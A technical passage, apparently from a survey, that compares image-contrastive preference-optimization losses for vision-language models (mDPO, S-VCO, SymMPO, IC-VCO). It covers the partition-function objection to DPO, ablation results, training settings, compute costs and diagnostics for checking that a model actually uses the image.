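The supervised run tested whether MVC's images and answers would help regardless of the training method, and the model did not improve. Supervised training raises the probability of each correct answer, but much of that increase can come from words that are predictable without the image. It includes no comparison that makes "cat" less probable when the picture shows a dog. The result may reflect the short length of MVC's answers as well as this missing contrast. The largest drops were on MM-Vet and LLaVABench (from 74.5 to 70.7 on the latter), which have open-ended questions, and a model that has learned to imitate short answers could lose marks there for saying less.

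Wu and colleagues also ranked the benchmarks by how much the base model's score drops without images. S-VCO's gains tend to be larger where this drop is larger, while supervised training does worse on the benchmarks that depend more on the image. This pattern is consistent with S-VCO improving visual grounding, but three of the most image-dependent benchmarks, MMHalBench, MM-Vet and LLaVABench, are also the three that GPT-4 marks, so the trend may partly come from the type of question.

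*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025), from another group, provides some support. It adds the four S-VCO terms, at a fifth of the weight, to text DPO and the basic image-contrast term. Its data combine MVC with three other sources. On LLaVA-v1.6-7B, the added terms lowered the MMHalBench hallucination rate from 45.8% to 32.3%, a difference of 13 questions, or about two standard errors. On Object HalBench, the share of responses with an invented object fell from 7.3% to 7.0%, a difference of one response in 300.

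The S-VCO terms alone did nearly as well on MMHalBench (34.4%) but worse on Object HalBench (9.3%). The added terms introduce the second direction and the no-image comparison together, so this experiment cannot separate their effects either.

### Problems that symmetry leaves in place

Training in both directions assumes that each answer is false for the other image. If both answers are true of both images, as with the two family meals in the section on rejected images, the loss penalizes a true answer in each direction.

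A partly failed edit can do more harm when training runs in both directions. Suppose the editor had to replace the dog with a cat but only turned the gray sofa red. Both pictures still show a dog, and the model can satisfy both directions by associating "dog" with gray sofas and "cat" with red ones. Training in one direction would only make the true answer, "dog", less probable when the sofa is red, while adding the second direction also makes the false answer, "cat", more probable. If the edit had changed nothing, the pair would do no harm, because two identical images always give the same probabilities. S-VCO still improved the base model on unprocessed pairs, which presumably include such failures, so it can tolerate some of them.

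Existing datasets with several images per question are rarely a ready source of symmetric pairs. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* used a vision-language model to check 100 pairs from MIA-DPO, a dataset whose extra images are distractors unrelated to the question, and found that only 21 were symmetric.

The second answer also costs money and takes computing time. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their symmetric method, even though they built a cheap pipeline for writing the answers. Requiring a second answer also rules out black images and many crops.

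Finally, the wording of the second answer can create a new shortcut. If people wrote the answers for the photographs and a language model wrote those for the edited copies, the trained model could match machine-like wording to edited-looking images. This would lower the loss in both directions because the rule depends on the combination of answer and image. The rewriting steps described earlier for MVC and the IC-VCO data offer some protection, but an answer's content can still reveal that it belongs to the edited image if the edited pictures tend to show stranger things than the photographs do.

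*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* raises a related objection to pairs whose second image is fully synthetic. Each answer then mismatches the wrong image so obviously that a model can get both directions right from the general scene, without using the detail the pair was supposed to teach.

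## Whether comparing across images breaks the DPO derivation

mDPO, its variants and S-VCO all compare the rewards of one answer under different inputs. DPO's derivation does not cover this case, as Liu and colleagues pointed out in 2025. The partition function $Z$, which cancels in text DPO, has a different value for each image. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* repeated the objection in 2026 as an argument for its own method, IC-VCO. The algebra is correct. How much harm the omission does in training is far less certain.

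### The term that the loss leaves out

In DPO, the reward of an answer is its implicit reward plus $\beta \log Z(m,x)$. For one answer under two images, the difference between the rewards is therefore

$$r(m_w,x,y_w) - r(m_l,x,y_w) = \hat r_\theta(m_w,x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(m_l,x,y_w) + \underbrace{\beta \log \frac{Z(m_w,x)}{Z(m_l,x)}}_{c}$$

The image-contrast term puts only the two implicit rewards into the sigmoid and leaves out $c$. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* describes $c$ as an uncontrolled offset that shifts the decision boundary differently for every training example.

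The quantity $\beta \log Z$ is a kind of soft maximum, lying between the average reward of the reference model's answers and the reward of the best possible answer. So $c$ roughly measures how much better an answer the true image allows than the rejected image. It is large if the true image has a clearly good answer and the rejected image has none, and near zero if each image has an equally good answer that the reference model is equally likely to give.

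### An example with two answers

Suppose the only possible answers are "dog" and "cat", the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 whatever the image, and $\beta$ is 1. With the photograph of the dog, "dog" earns a reward of 1 and "cat" a reward of 0, so

$$Z = 0.5\,e^{1} + 0.5\,e^{0} = 1.859$$

A black image supports neither answer, so both rewards are 0 and $Z$ is 1. The loss then omits $\log 1.859$, or 0.62. Editing the photograph to replace the dog with a cat swaps the two rewards, but $Z$ is still 1.859, so the two $\log Z$ terms cancel and the loss omits nothing.

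| Image | Reward of "dog" | Reward of "cat" | $Z$ | Omitted term if this is the rejected image | Ideal probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | 1 | 0 | 1.859 | (true image) | 0.731 |
| Black | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| Edited copy with a cat | 0 | 1 | 1.859 | 0 | 0.269 |

The last column gives the exact solution to the problem DPO is meant to solve, which is to maximize reward under a given penalty for moving away from the reference model.

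Omitting $c$ can train a model toward the wrong margin. Suppose people judged which of two images "dog" fits better, and chose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The reward of "dog" is 1 higher for the dog photograph than for either of the other images, so people would choose the photograph 73% of the time in both cases. A model fitted to these choices without $c$ has to reach an implicit-reward margin of 1 in both cases. This is right for the edited copy, where the ideal margin is $\log(0.731/0.269)$, or 1, but too large for the black image, where it is $\log(0.731/0.5)$, or 0.38.

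If text DPO holds "dog" at 0.731 under the dog photograph, the model can reach a margin of 1 over the black image only by lowering "dog" to 0.269 there. It would then answer "cat" to a black rectangle nearly three times out of four. (A real model has other answers available, and some of the lost probability might go to a harmless one such as "The picture is black.")

The omission should therefore matter most for rejected images that support no good answer, such as black images or heavy noise, and least for symmetric pairs. Training a symmetric pair in both directions helps further, because the omitted term is $c$ in one direction and $-c$ in the other, so the two errors partly cancel. They do not cancel exactly because each passes through its own log-sigmoid.

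Lowering $\beta$ does not remove the problem. With the same rewards and the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, the omitted term for the black image is 0.93.

### What the omission changes in training

Real datasets contain no such shares of votes. The true image wins every comparison, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, with or without $c$. What $c$ changes is the strength of the push. Liu and colleagues derive this in an appendix. If $u$ is the margin between the two implicit rewards, the gradients are

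$$\text{with } c:\; -\sigma(-(u+c))\,\nabla_\theta u \qquad\qquad \text{without } c:\; -\sigma(-u)\,\nabla_\theta u$$

For any single pair, the weight differs but the direction is the same, because $Z$ depends on the reward and the reference model but not on the model in training, as Rafailov and colleagues note in their original derivation. At the start of training, the pair with the black image in the example should have a weight of 0.35 but gets 0.5.

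Liu and colleagues conclude that a model trained without $c$ focuses too much on images with little information and too little on complex ones. The example is consistent with the first half of that conclusion. Their derivation doesn't show whether the effect is big enough to notice. It may be small, since MFPO's hallucination rate barely changed when its image-contrast term had five times the weight. But that test changed the weight of all pairs equally, while $c$ differs from pair to pair.

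### SymMPO: two answers under each image

SymMPO, by Liu and colleagues, avoids the mismatch by going back to comparisons between answers. It takes two images with a correct answer each, say the dog photograph $m_1$ with $y_1$ and a similar photograph of a cat $m_2$ with $y_2$. Under each image, the model has to prefer the answer that belongs to it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(m_1,x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(m_1,x,y_2)\big) - \log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(m_2,x,y_2) - \hat r_\theta(m_2,x,y_1)\big)$$

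Each bracket contains only one image, so its $Z$ cancels exactly as in text DPO.

A second term keeps the two margins similar in size. With $\rho(m,y)$ for the log of the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{margin}} = \big(\Delta_1 - \Delta_2\big)^2, \qquad \Delta_1 = \rho(m_1,y_1) - \rho(m_1,y_2), \quad \Delta_2 = \rho(m_2,y_2) - \rho(m_2,y_1)$$

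Liu and colleagues reason that two nearly identical images should produce nearly equal margins. Regrouping the four values gives a further reason for the term:

$$\Delta_1 - \Delta_2 = \big[\rho(m_1,y_1) + \rho(m_2,y_1)\big] - \big[\rho(m_1,y_2) + \rho(m_2,y_2)\big]$$

This is how much training has favored the first answer over the second regardless of the image. If training has only raised the log-probability of $y_1$ by 5 under both images, then $\Delta_1$ is 5, $\Delta_2$ is −5 and the penalty is 100. The margin term thus penalizes the text-only learning that image-contrastive training is meant to prevent.

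The full loss also has ordinary text DPO on the first image, with a separate wrong answer, and an anchor for each image's correct answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SymMPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pair}} + 0.0001\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{margin}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}}$$

The printed margin term omits $\beta$, which is set to 0.1 in the other terms. The printed version is the better one to reimplement, because the term's weight makes little sense if $\beta$ is included. For log-ratio margins of 20 and 10, the weighted term is 0.01 without $\beta$ and 0.0001 with it.

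Open models can supply all the answers. Qwen2.5-VL-32B writes a detailed caption of the image, and the reference model writes several responses to the question. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then writes a correct answer from the claims in these responses that agree with the caption, and a wrong answer from the claims that don't. The same pipeline produces the second image's correct answer. Any mistake in the caption carries over into the training data. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is why both SymMPO and their own run of mDPO did worse than text DPO on Object HalBench, which tests detailed descriptions.

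They removed each new part in turn on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Version of SymMPO | HallusionBench accuracy (%) | Object HalBench responses with an invented object (%) | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 44.3 | 19.5 | 2.89 | 42.7 |
| No pair term | 43.2 | 18.1 | 2.53 | 50.0 |
| No margin term | 44.5 | 21.1 | 2.40 | 54.2 |
| No anchors | 40.8 | 21.6 | 2.39 | 59.4 |

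The pair term carries out the repair, but removing it hurt MMHalBench results the least of the three terms. It added seven hallucinated answers out of 96, about one standard error, and slightly improved the Object HalBench rate. Removing the margin term added eleven. This is surprising because, in the example above, the margin term pulls on the two margins only about a third and a seventh as hard as the pair term does. Part of the increase may be due to chance.

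### IC-VCO: both images in one context

IC-VCO puts the dog photograph and its edited copy into the same input, $M = [m_1, m_2]$. The question alone would now be ambiguous, so the prompt ends with an instruction to respond based on the first or the second image. Write $\hat x_1$ for the prompt that targets the dog photograph. The model compares the two answers in this shared context:

$$p_{\mathrm{multi}} = \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(M,\hat x_1,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(M,\hat x_1,y_2)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{multi}} = -\log p_{\mathrm{multi}}$$

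Both answers have the same images and prompt, so they share the partition function $Z(M,\hat x_1)$, which cancels. The order of the images is random in each example so that the model cannot learn to favor a position.

In use, however, the model normally receives a single image. IC-VCO therefore trains a single-image branch alongside, which is text DPO between $y_1$ and $y_2$ with the dog photograph alone. On edited data, this branch scores only the tokens in which the two answers differ. Let $p_{\mathrm{single}}$ be the probability that it assigns to the correct preference. A distillation term then pulls this probability towards that of the multi-image branch:

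$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distil}} = -\,p_{\mathrm{multi}} \log p_{\mathrm{single}} - (1 - p_{\mathrm{multi}}) \log (1 - p_{\mathrm{single}})$$

It applies only if the multi-image branch ranks the answers correctly ($p_{\mathrm{multi}} > 0.5$) and the single-image branch is less confident ($p_{\mathrm{single}} < p_{\mathrm{multi}}$). Training treats $p_{\mathrm{multi}}$ as a constant here, so the better branch does not move towards the worse one.

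With an anchor in each branch, the loss for the dog photograph is

$$\mathcal{L}_{1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[0.75\,(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{multi}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{multi\,anchor}}) + 1.75\,(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{single}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{single\,anchor}}) + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distil}}\Big]$$

and the total adds the same expression with the edited copy as the target and the answers exchanged.

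The distillation term is weaker than its place in the design suggests. Suppose $p_{\mathrm{multi}}$ is 0.8 and $p_{\mathrm{single}}$ is 0.6. The distillation term then pushes the single-image margin up by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, while the single-image loss already pushes it up by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. After weighting, these pushes become 0.06 and 0.70, so distillation adds less than a tenth to the push from the single-image loss.

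The ablation on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B with edited images fits this estimate. The scores are averages over five benchmarks.

| Version of IC-VCO | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 63.35 | |
| No anchors | 61.15 | −2.20 |
| No single-image branch | 62.69 | −0.66 |
| No distillation | 63.04 | −0.31 |
| No restriction to changed tokens | 63.10 | −0.25 |
| Gradient also flows into the multi-image branch | 63.12 | −0.23 |
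| Distillation without its two conditions | 63.22 | −0.13 |

Each version has only one score, so the changes of 0.3 points or less could easily be chance. Removing the anchors lowered the score more than three times as much as removing anything else. Most of that drop came from questions about attributes, existence and general perception. Overall accuracy on HallusionBench fell only from 63.5% to 63.1%.

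The table has no version of IC-VCO without the multi-image branch, so we can't isolate what the repair contributes. The nearest substitute is text DPO on the same edited data, which scored 60.40. IC-VCO without anchors scored 61.15, so the multi-image branch and distillation together seem to add about 0.75 points when neither method has an anchor.

The anchor is also a problem for the claim that these methods follow DPO strictly. It compares an implicit reward with a fixed value, and the implicit reward differs from DPO's reward by $\beta \log Z$, which nothing cancels. Both repaired methods therefore keep a term with a leftover $Z$, and in IC-VCO that term is the most useful of the parts tested.

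Late in training, the multi-image branch ranked the answers correctly 8.4 percentage points more often when the target was the second image than when it was the first. The difference was only 0.6 points in the single-image branch, which reflects how people would use the model, so little of this order bias carried over to normal use.

### What the repairs give up

SymMPO and IC-VCO remove the mismatch by comparing two answers in one context, then repeating the comparison with the other image as the target. This drops the comparison that defines image-contrastive training, in which the answer stays fixed while the image changes.

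Fixing the input instead of the answer exchanges one bias for another. When the answer is fixed, any preference for its wording cancels within each comparison, but a bias against edited-looking images remains. When the input is fixed, a bias against the image cancels along with $Z$, but a preference for one answer's wording remains. Only the second direction of the comparison corrects that preference, because the favored wording is then the wrong answer. S-VCO uses symmetry to stop the model from learning which images look edited, whereas SymMPO and IC-VCO need it to stop the model from learning to favor an answer for its wording.

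Like S-VCO, both repairs need a correct answer for each rejected image. IC-VCO also needs a base model that accepts several images at once, and *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* first fine-tuned its models on multi-image examples so that they would follow the instruction about the target. A developer who already has good symmetric pairs can compare answers under each image with little extra work. A developer who has only cropped or noised images must either accept the mismatch or train without those images.

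### Justifying the comparison in other ways

The objection assumes that rewards can be compared across images. Comparisons between answers to the same image and question cannot establish this, because adding any amount that depends only on the image and question leaves those comparisons unchanged. So one may subtract $\beta \log Z(m,x)$ from the reward without changing the ideal model. The new partition function is then 1 for every image, and the image-contrast formula is exact for the new reward.

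In the two-answer example, the new reward of "dog" is 0.38 for the dog photograph and 0 for the black image. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that people would choose the photograph 59% of the time instead of 73%. Which figure is closer to what people would do is an empirical question that can't be settled from the training data, because the rejected image is labeled the loser by construction, without anyone choosing between the two. Leaving out $c$ is therefore a choice of reward scale and not necessarily a mistake, though mDPO does not defend it.

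The image-contrast term can also do without rewards altogether. Take one answer and two images, and ask which image the answer describes. If both are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(m_w \mid y_w) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w,x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w,x) + \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l,x)} = \sigma\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w,x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l,x)}\right)$$

The negative logarithm of this probability is an ordinary contrastive loss, the kind that trains a classifier to match texts with images. It contains no reward, so it has no $Z$. mDPO's term is the same loss, except that it subtracts the reference model's gap from the trained model's gap and multiplies the difference by $\beta$. These changes affect the size of each pair's gradient, and neither needs DPO's derivation.

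Neither of the two papers that raise the objection considers these replies, which are based on reasoning from the formulas, not on experiments. Treating the loss as contrastive also means losing DPO's guarantee that the trained model is the optimal solution to a known objective. A contrastive loss gives no principle for how wide the gap should become, and $\beta$ is only a scale to tune. However, mDPO's full loss, with its anchor, never had DPO's guarantee.

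The closest published example is the final loss in *PEA-DPO*, by Feng and colleagues. They start from text DPO plus mDPO's image-contrast term and then drop the reference model, mainly to save computation. The image term becomes

$$\max\left(0,\; \gamma_m - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w,x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l,x)}{|y_w|}\right)$$

where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\gamma_m$ is a target, set to 4.5. The loss is zero once the average gap per token reaches the target. With no reference model and no reward, $Z$ does not come up.

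A gap of 4.5 per token means the average token is 90 times as probable under the true image. The rejected image is a copy of the original with 9% of it masked, chosen from 30 random attempts for having the lowest CLIP similarity to the original. Few answers can depend that heavily on such a small region. The loss therefore probably pushes on nearly every pair with constant force until training ends, whereas the push from mDPO's term fades as the margin grows.

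### How much the mismatch costs

*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* tried to measure the harm from this mismatch by comparing training on the image-contrast term alone with training on text DPO alone. The image-contrast term scored 1.97 points lower on synthetic images and 0.56 points lower on edited ones. The paper treats this gap as the practical effect of the mismatch.

The two losses also differ in ways other than $Z$. Text DPO compares "dog" with "cat" for the same photograph, so it directly lowers the probability of a wrong answer that the model might give. The image-contrast term doesn't include "cat". The model can also reduce the image-contrast loss by rejecting an image for its style, a shortcut that text DPO rules out because both answers share the image. Any of these differences could produce the gap.

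The shortcut and the mismatch both predict a smaller gap on edited images, so the smaller gap does not help to decide between them. Edited images are harder to recognize by style, which should make the shortcut matter less. They are also more likely to allow an equally good answer of their own, which brings the two values of $Z$ closer together and should make the mismatch matter less.

A second test in the same paper has the same weakness, because it also replaced a comparison between answers with a comparison between inputs. It kept both images in the context and fixed the answer, so only the instruction about the target image differed between the two sides. This brought back a mismatch in $Z$, and the scores fell again, though by less than in the single-image test.

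Results from other groups suggest that $Z$ is not the main cause. In Feng and colleagues' ablation on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the MMHalBench score was 2.11 before training, 2.44 with their image term alone, 2.81 with their text term alone and 3.02 with both. Their image term omits no $Z$, yet alone it still scored lower than the text term. In a 2025 reply to reviewers, Li and colleagues reported a similar ablation of MISP-DPO, the method with three rejected images. Its image loss does omit $Z$. Accuracy on HallusionBench was 61.6% with the image loss alone, 63.5% with the text loss alone and 65.5% with both.

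A loss that compares images therefore seems weaker than one that compares answers when each is used alone, whether or not the image loss leaves out a partition function. Both ablations also found that adding the image loss to the text loss helped. mDPO combines them this way, and testing the image-contrast term alone does not measure this benefit. In the earlier comparison of six methods, mDPO scored 1.3 to 1.6 points above text DPO on the model used for these tests, despite the mismatch. Much of that lead may come from its anchor, given how much IC-VCO's score dropped without one.

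Direct comparisons between mismatched and repaired losses are no clearer. In the earlier test of rejected images, SymMPO beat mDPO with every kind except black images. The omitted term should be largest for black images, but SymMPO may have failed there because it had no useful second answer. When Li and colleagues ran SymMPO for their reviewers, MISP-DPO had slightly higher accuracy on HallusionBench (57.5% against 57.1%) and SymMPO had the higher MMHalBench score (3.61 against 3.51). The two methods also differ in their images, their number of comparisons and their extra terms, so these close results are weak evidence about the effect of $Z$.

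A clean experiment would keep the image-contrast term as it is and add only $c$. This requires an explicit reward model that can score answers to both images. For each image, the experimenter would sample answers from the reference model, average $e^{r/\beta}$ over them to estimate $Z$, and include the resulting offset in the sigmoid. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, a few high-scoring answers would dominate that average, so the estimate would need many samples or a larger $\beta$. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* describes direct estimation as difficult because DPO's reward is only implicit. Neither that paper nor Liu and colleagues tried it with a separate reward model.

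## Running the training and checking that the image is used

The steps are the same for all of these losses: choose the data, make and screen the rejected images, store the reference model's log-probabilities, set the weights, train, and check the result. The checks deserve as much care as the training, because any of these losses can fall without the model using the image more.

### Preparing the examples

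Each example for the basic loss needs an image, a question, a correct answer and a wrong one. About 10,000 examples were enough for the published mDPO results, and the other methods in the settings table below used between 11,000 and 21,000.

The developer should first hold out some pairs. Wu and colleagues held out 240 of their 11,149 pairs at random. If a dataset contains several edits of the same photograph, a random split can put one edit in the training set and another in the held-out set, so splitting by photograph is safer.

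Some recipes begin with supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers, so that preference training does not start from answers the model would almost never write. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* did this for all six methods it compared, using one epoch (one pass through the data), a learning rate of 2e-5 and a batch size of 128. It then used the fine-tuned model as both the starting point and the reference model for preference training.

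The next step is to make the rejected images, using one of the methods compared in an earlier section. Before training the vision-language model, a developer can measure how easy these images are to spot by training a small classifier, on the images alone, to separate them from the true ones. If the classifier is nearly always right, the vision-language model can probably learn the same cue. This matters most for losses in which the altered image is always the rejected one.

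### Storing the reference log-probabilities

The reference model never changes, so it needs to score each combination of image and answer only once. For mDPO, this means storing three numbers per example.

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so scoring with the reference model adds about a third to each training step. Computing the scores once and storing them saves about a sixth of the total computation over three epochs. Over a single epoch it saves none, but the reference model no longer has to be in memory during training.

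The stored reference scores are valid only for the exact images used to compute them. A program that draws a new random crop in every epoch can't use them, so the developer should make the crops once and save them. TRL, a common open-source training library, can store reference scores with its `precompute_ref_log_probs` option. According to Mintlify's *dpo trainer*, a copy of the library's documentation, this option does not work with a reference model that changes during training.

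The same page gives a default limit of 1,024 tokens per sequence, and the program cuts off the end of any longer sequence. LLaVA-1.5 turns an image into 576 tokens, and models that divide a picture into tiles can use several thousand. If the limit includes image tokens, a large image may leave too little room for the answer. Cutting from the start instead could remove part of the image, so it is worth checking that the longest example fits.

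Before the first update, each of mDPO's three losses should be 0.693, for a total of 2.08. If the total is clearly different, the two scoring runs probably resized the images or formatted the prompts differently.

The stored scores can also be used to screen the examples, since sorting by reference gap puts the suspicious ones at the two ends. A very large gap suggests that the rejected image is too obviously different. A gap near zero may mean that the answer is still true of the rejected image, or that the pair is sound and the model handles it badly, so a person should look at these pairs before deleting any.

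### Published settings

LoRA, in the table below, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Its rank sets the size of these matrices, and its alpha scales their effect. The numbers of updates are calculated from the other rows.

| Setting | mDPO | SymMPO | S-VCO | IC-VCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | about 10,000 | about 21,400 | 10,909 | 19,453 (edited data) |
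| $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 for both terms | 0.1 |
| Anchor value | 0 | 0 | No anchor | 0 |
| Weights | All 1 | Text DPO 1, pair 0.5, margin 0.0001, anchors 1 | All 1 | Multi-image 0.75, single-image 1.75, distillation 0.3 |
| Learning rate | 1e-5 | 5e-6 | 1e-6 | 5e-6 |
| Epochs | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Batch size | 32 | 64 | 32 | 64 |
| Updates | about 940 | about 670 | about 680 | about 300 |
| LoRA rank / alpha | 64 / 128 | Not stated | Not stated | 128 / 256 |
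| Graphics processors | Not stated | 4 A100 (40 GB) | 8 A100 (80 GB) | 8 H20 |

Wang and colleagues also raised the learning rate gradually over the first tenth of the mDPO run and then lowered it along a cosine curve.

All four recipes use $\beta = 0.1$, but none of the papers shows that this is the best value, and the audio experiment by Cosgrove and colleagues did better with 0.2. The learning rates differ by a factor of ten. For a first run of the basic loss with LoRA, a cautious choice is a learning rate of 5e-6 for one or two epochs, with equal weights and the anchor at zero.

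The learning rate can also distort comparisons between datasets. S-VCO's rate of 1e-6 is for MVC, the filtered collection of image pairs. For mDPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Wu and colleagues lowered the rate on MVC to 1e-7 because training was unstable, but used 1e-5 on the Silkie data. With a rate a hundred times lower, the model may have changed too little, so mDPO's smaller gain from MVC on this model is weak evidence about whether the dataset suits mDPO.

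IC-VCO seems less sensitive to its distillation threshold. In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.7 changed the average score by at most 0.23 points.

### Cost per example

The compute needed for training depends mainly on how many sequences the model has to score. A sequence is one answer together with its question and any images. The counts below are calculated from the loss formulas and are not measured training times. The last column assumes 576 tokens per image and 100 tokens for the question and answer together.

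| Method | Sequences per example | Tokens relative to text DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text DPO | 2 | 1.0 |
| mDPO | 3 | 1.5 |
| SymMPO | 5 | 2.5 |
| S-VCO | 6, of which 2 have no image | 2.1 |
| IC-VCO | 8, of which 4 have two images | 5.7 |

Computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so mDPO should need about 1.5 times as much as text DPO. S-VCO scores more sequences than SymMPO but should need slightly less computation, because two of its sequences contain only text. IC-VCO needs by far the most, since half of its sequences carry two images.

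These figures make the symmetric methods look less efficient than they are, because SymMPO, S-VCO and IC-VCO learn from two images and two correct answers per example. Running mDPO on both halves of a symmetric pair takes six sequences, all with an image, so it takes three times as much compute as text DPO on one half and more than S-VCO on the whole pair. If each image's correct answer serves as the other's wrong answer, two of the six sequences are duplicates, and a program that handles both halves together needs to process only four.

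Memory use also grows. A pair's weight in the gradient depends on its whole margin, so the simplest implementation keeps all of an example's sequences in memory until the backward pass. On a small GPU, this may mean processing fewer examples at a time and using more gradient accumulation steps per update.

### What to log

Three quantities show most of what can go wrong with the image-contrast term:

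- the log-probability of the correct answer under the true image;
- the log-probability of the same answer under the rejected image;
- the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly.

Ranking accuracy can be computed from rewards or from the trained model's log-probabilities. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defines its logged accuracy as how often the chosen reward exceeds the rejected one. Because these rewards measure change from the reference model, the accuracy can reach 100% while every answer is still more probable under the wrong image. A developer should therefore also log how often the trained model gives the answer a higher log-probability under the true image than under the wrong one.

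TRL's standard metrics compare two answers, so the developer has to add separate logs for the image comparison. Averaging the two comparisons would hide a failure in either.

| Log-probability, true image | Log-probability, rejected image | Pairs ranked correctly (by reward) | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises or holds steady | Falls | Climbs gradually | Training works as intended, subject to the checks below |
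| Changes little | Drops sharply | Nearly all, almost at once | The rejected images are too easy |
| Falls | Falls faster | Climbs | The correct answer is losing probability |
| Rises | Rises equally | Stays near half | The model is learning the answer's wording |
| Changes little | Changes little | Stays near half | The answer fits both images, or the learning rate is too low |

### Ranking accuracy that is too good

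*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) is a text-only example of the second row of the table. It trained an 8-billion-parameter and a 30-billion-parameter model on preference pairs. In the smaller model's data, the presence or absence of a reasoning block was enough to separate 88.1% of the pairs. That model's training accuracy reached 100% by step 50. Its validation accuracy was 98.5% after only 14% of the epoch and rose 0.7 points over the rest of the run.

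The same cue separated only 1.3% of the larger model's pairs, and that model's accuracy settled at 92.6%. The two models differ in size as well as data, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, the rewards suggest that the smaller model learned the easy cue. Both models gave the preferred answers almost the same reward early on, but the smaller model's reward for the rejected answers had dropped to about −76 a fifth of the way through the epoch.

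Validation accuracy did not reveal the problem here because the validation pairs contained the same cue. An image-contrastive run with black rejected images would have the same problem, since its held-out pairs would also contain black images.

In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, models trained on edited pairs had lower ranking accuracy during training than models trained on synthetic pairs, whether the input contained one image or two. They nevertheless did slightly better on benchmarks, so a developer who chose between the datasets by training accuracy would have picked the worse one. This accuracy measures IC-VCO's ranking of two answers, which is similar to, but not the same as, ranking two images.

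Low accuracy doesn't prove that the data is good, though, because the model also can't rank pairs in which a failed edit left the photograph unchanged. To separate hard pairs from broken ones, someone has to look at a sample of the pairs that the model still gets wrong at the end of training.

### A margin that hides a falling answer

The loss and the margin can both look good while the correct answer is losing probability. *ACPO* (2026) tracked the two rewards during text DPO on vision-language models. The correct answer's reward rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while the wrong answer's reward fell to −25, a margin of 27. With the paper's own method, which restrains this decline, the rewards ended at about +10 and −20, a margin of 30. The margins alone would barely have distinguished the two runs.

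A reward of +2 still means that the correct answer is more probable than under the reference model. A developer who checked only whether the final reward was positive would therefore miss the decline from the earlier peak.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows the extreme case in a toy problem for text models, where DPO drove the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answer towards zero. Since the probabilities of all answers add up to one, the lost probability must have gone to answers outside the pair, and the preference data contains no information about the quality of those answers.

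If the answer's log-probability under the true image falls during an image-contrastive run, a heavier anchor is the first remedy to try. If it still falls, a lower learning rate or an earlier stop may help. Reading some of the model's answers at that point is also useful, because a sudden rise in repetition or odd wording would show that probability has shifted to that kind of text.

### The perplexity probe

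Training logs show how the model behaves on the kind of pairs it trained on. To check more directly whether the model uses the image, a developer can take held-out pairs and score the same answer with the matching image, with a contradicting image and with no image.

Wu and colleagues ran this probe on a base model in the perplexity test described earlier, where captions were most probable with no image and least probable with the matching image. They take the result as evidence that the model does not use visual information. A developer could check the effect of training by running the probe before and after it and comparing the results.

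However, a base model can produce this order even if it uses the image. An image can change the probability of every caption, for example because having a picture makes a long description more likely, or because photographs and generated images affect the model's output differently. The invented log-probabilities below show how this could happen.

| Caption | Dog photograph | Edited copy with a cat | No image |
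|---|---|---|---|
| "A brown dog is lying on the sofa" | −20 | −18 | −16 |
| "A brown cat is lying on the sofa" | −26 | −19 | −17 |

The dog caption follows the order that Wu and colleagues found. Yet the model favors the dog caption over the cat caption by 6 when given the dog photograph and by 1 when given no image, so it has clearly used the animal in the picture. The edited copy only makes both captions more probable than the photograph does.

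Scoring both captions under both images removes this effect. Adding the two gaps between matching and contradicting images gives (−20 + 18) + (−19 + 26) = 5. As in symmetric training, effects of one image or one caption alone cancel out, so a positive sum means that the model connects the captions with the right images. This model fails the stricter test, in which each caption must be more probable under its own image than under the other.

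Scoring only the words that differ between the captions also helps. Perplexity averages over the whole caption, and most words in it fit both images, so a clear change in the score for "dog" can be hard to see in the average.

An accuracy of 80% on 240 held-out pairs, like those of Wu and colleagues, has a standard error of about 2.6 points. That is precise enough to detect a large change but not to rank two similar training recipes.

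### Unfamiliar changes and missing images

A model trained on crops should also be tested on edited copies, noisy images and similar photographs. Suppose it gives the answer a higher probability under the true image for 95% of held-out crops but only 55% of edited copies. Edited copies are harder, so the useful baseline is the model's accuracy on them before training. If that was also 55%, the model has mostly learned to recognize crops.

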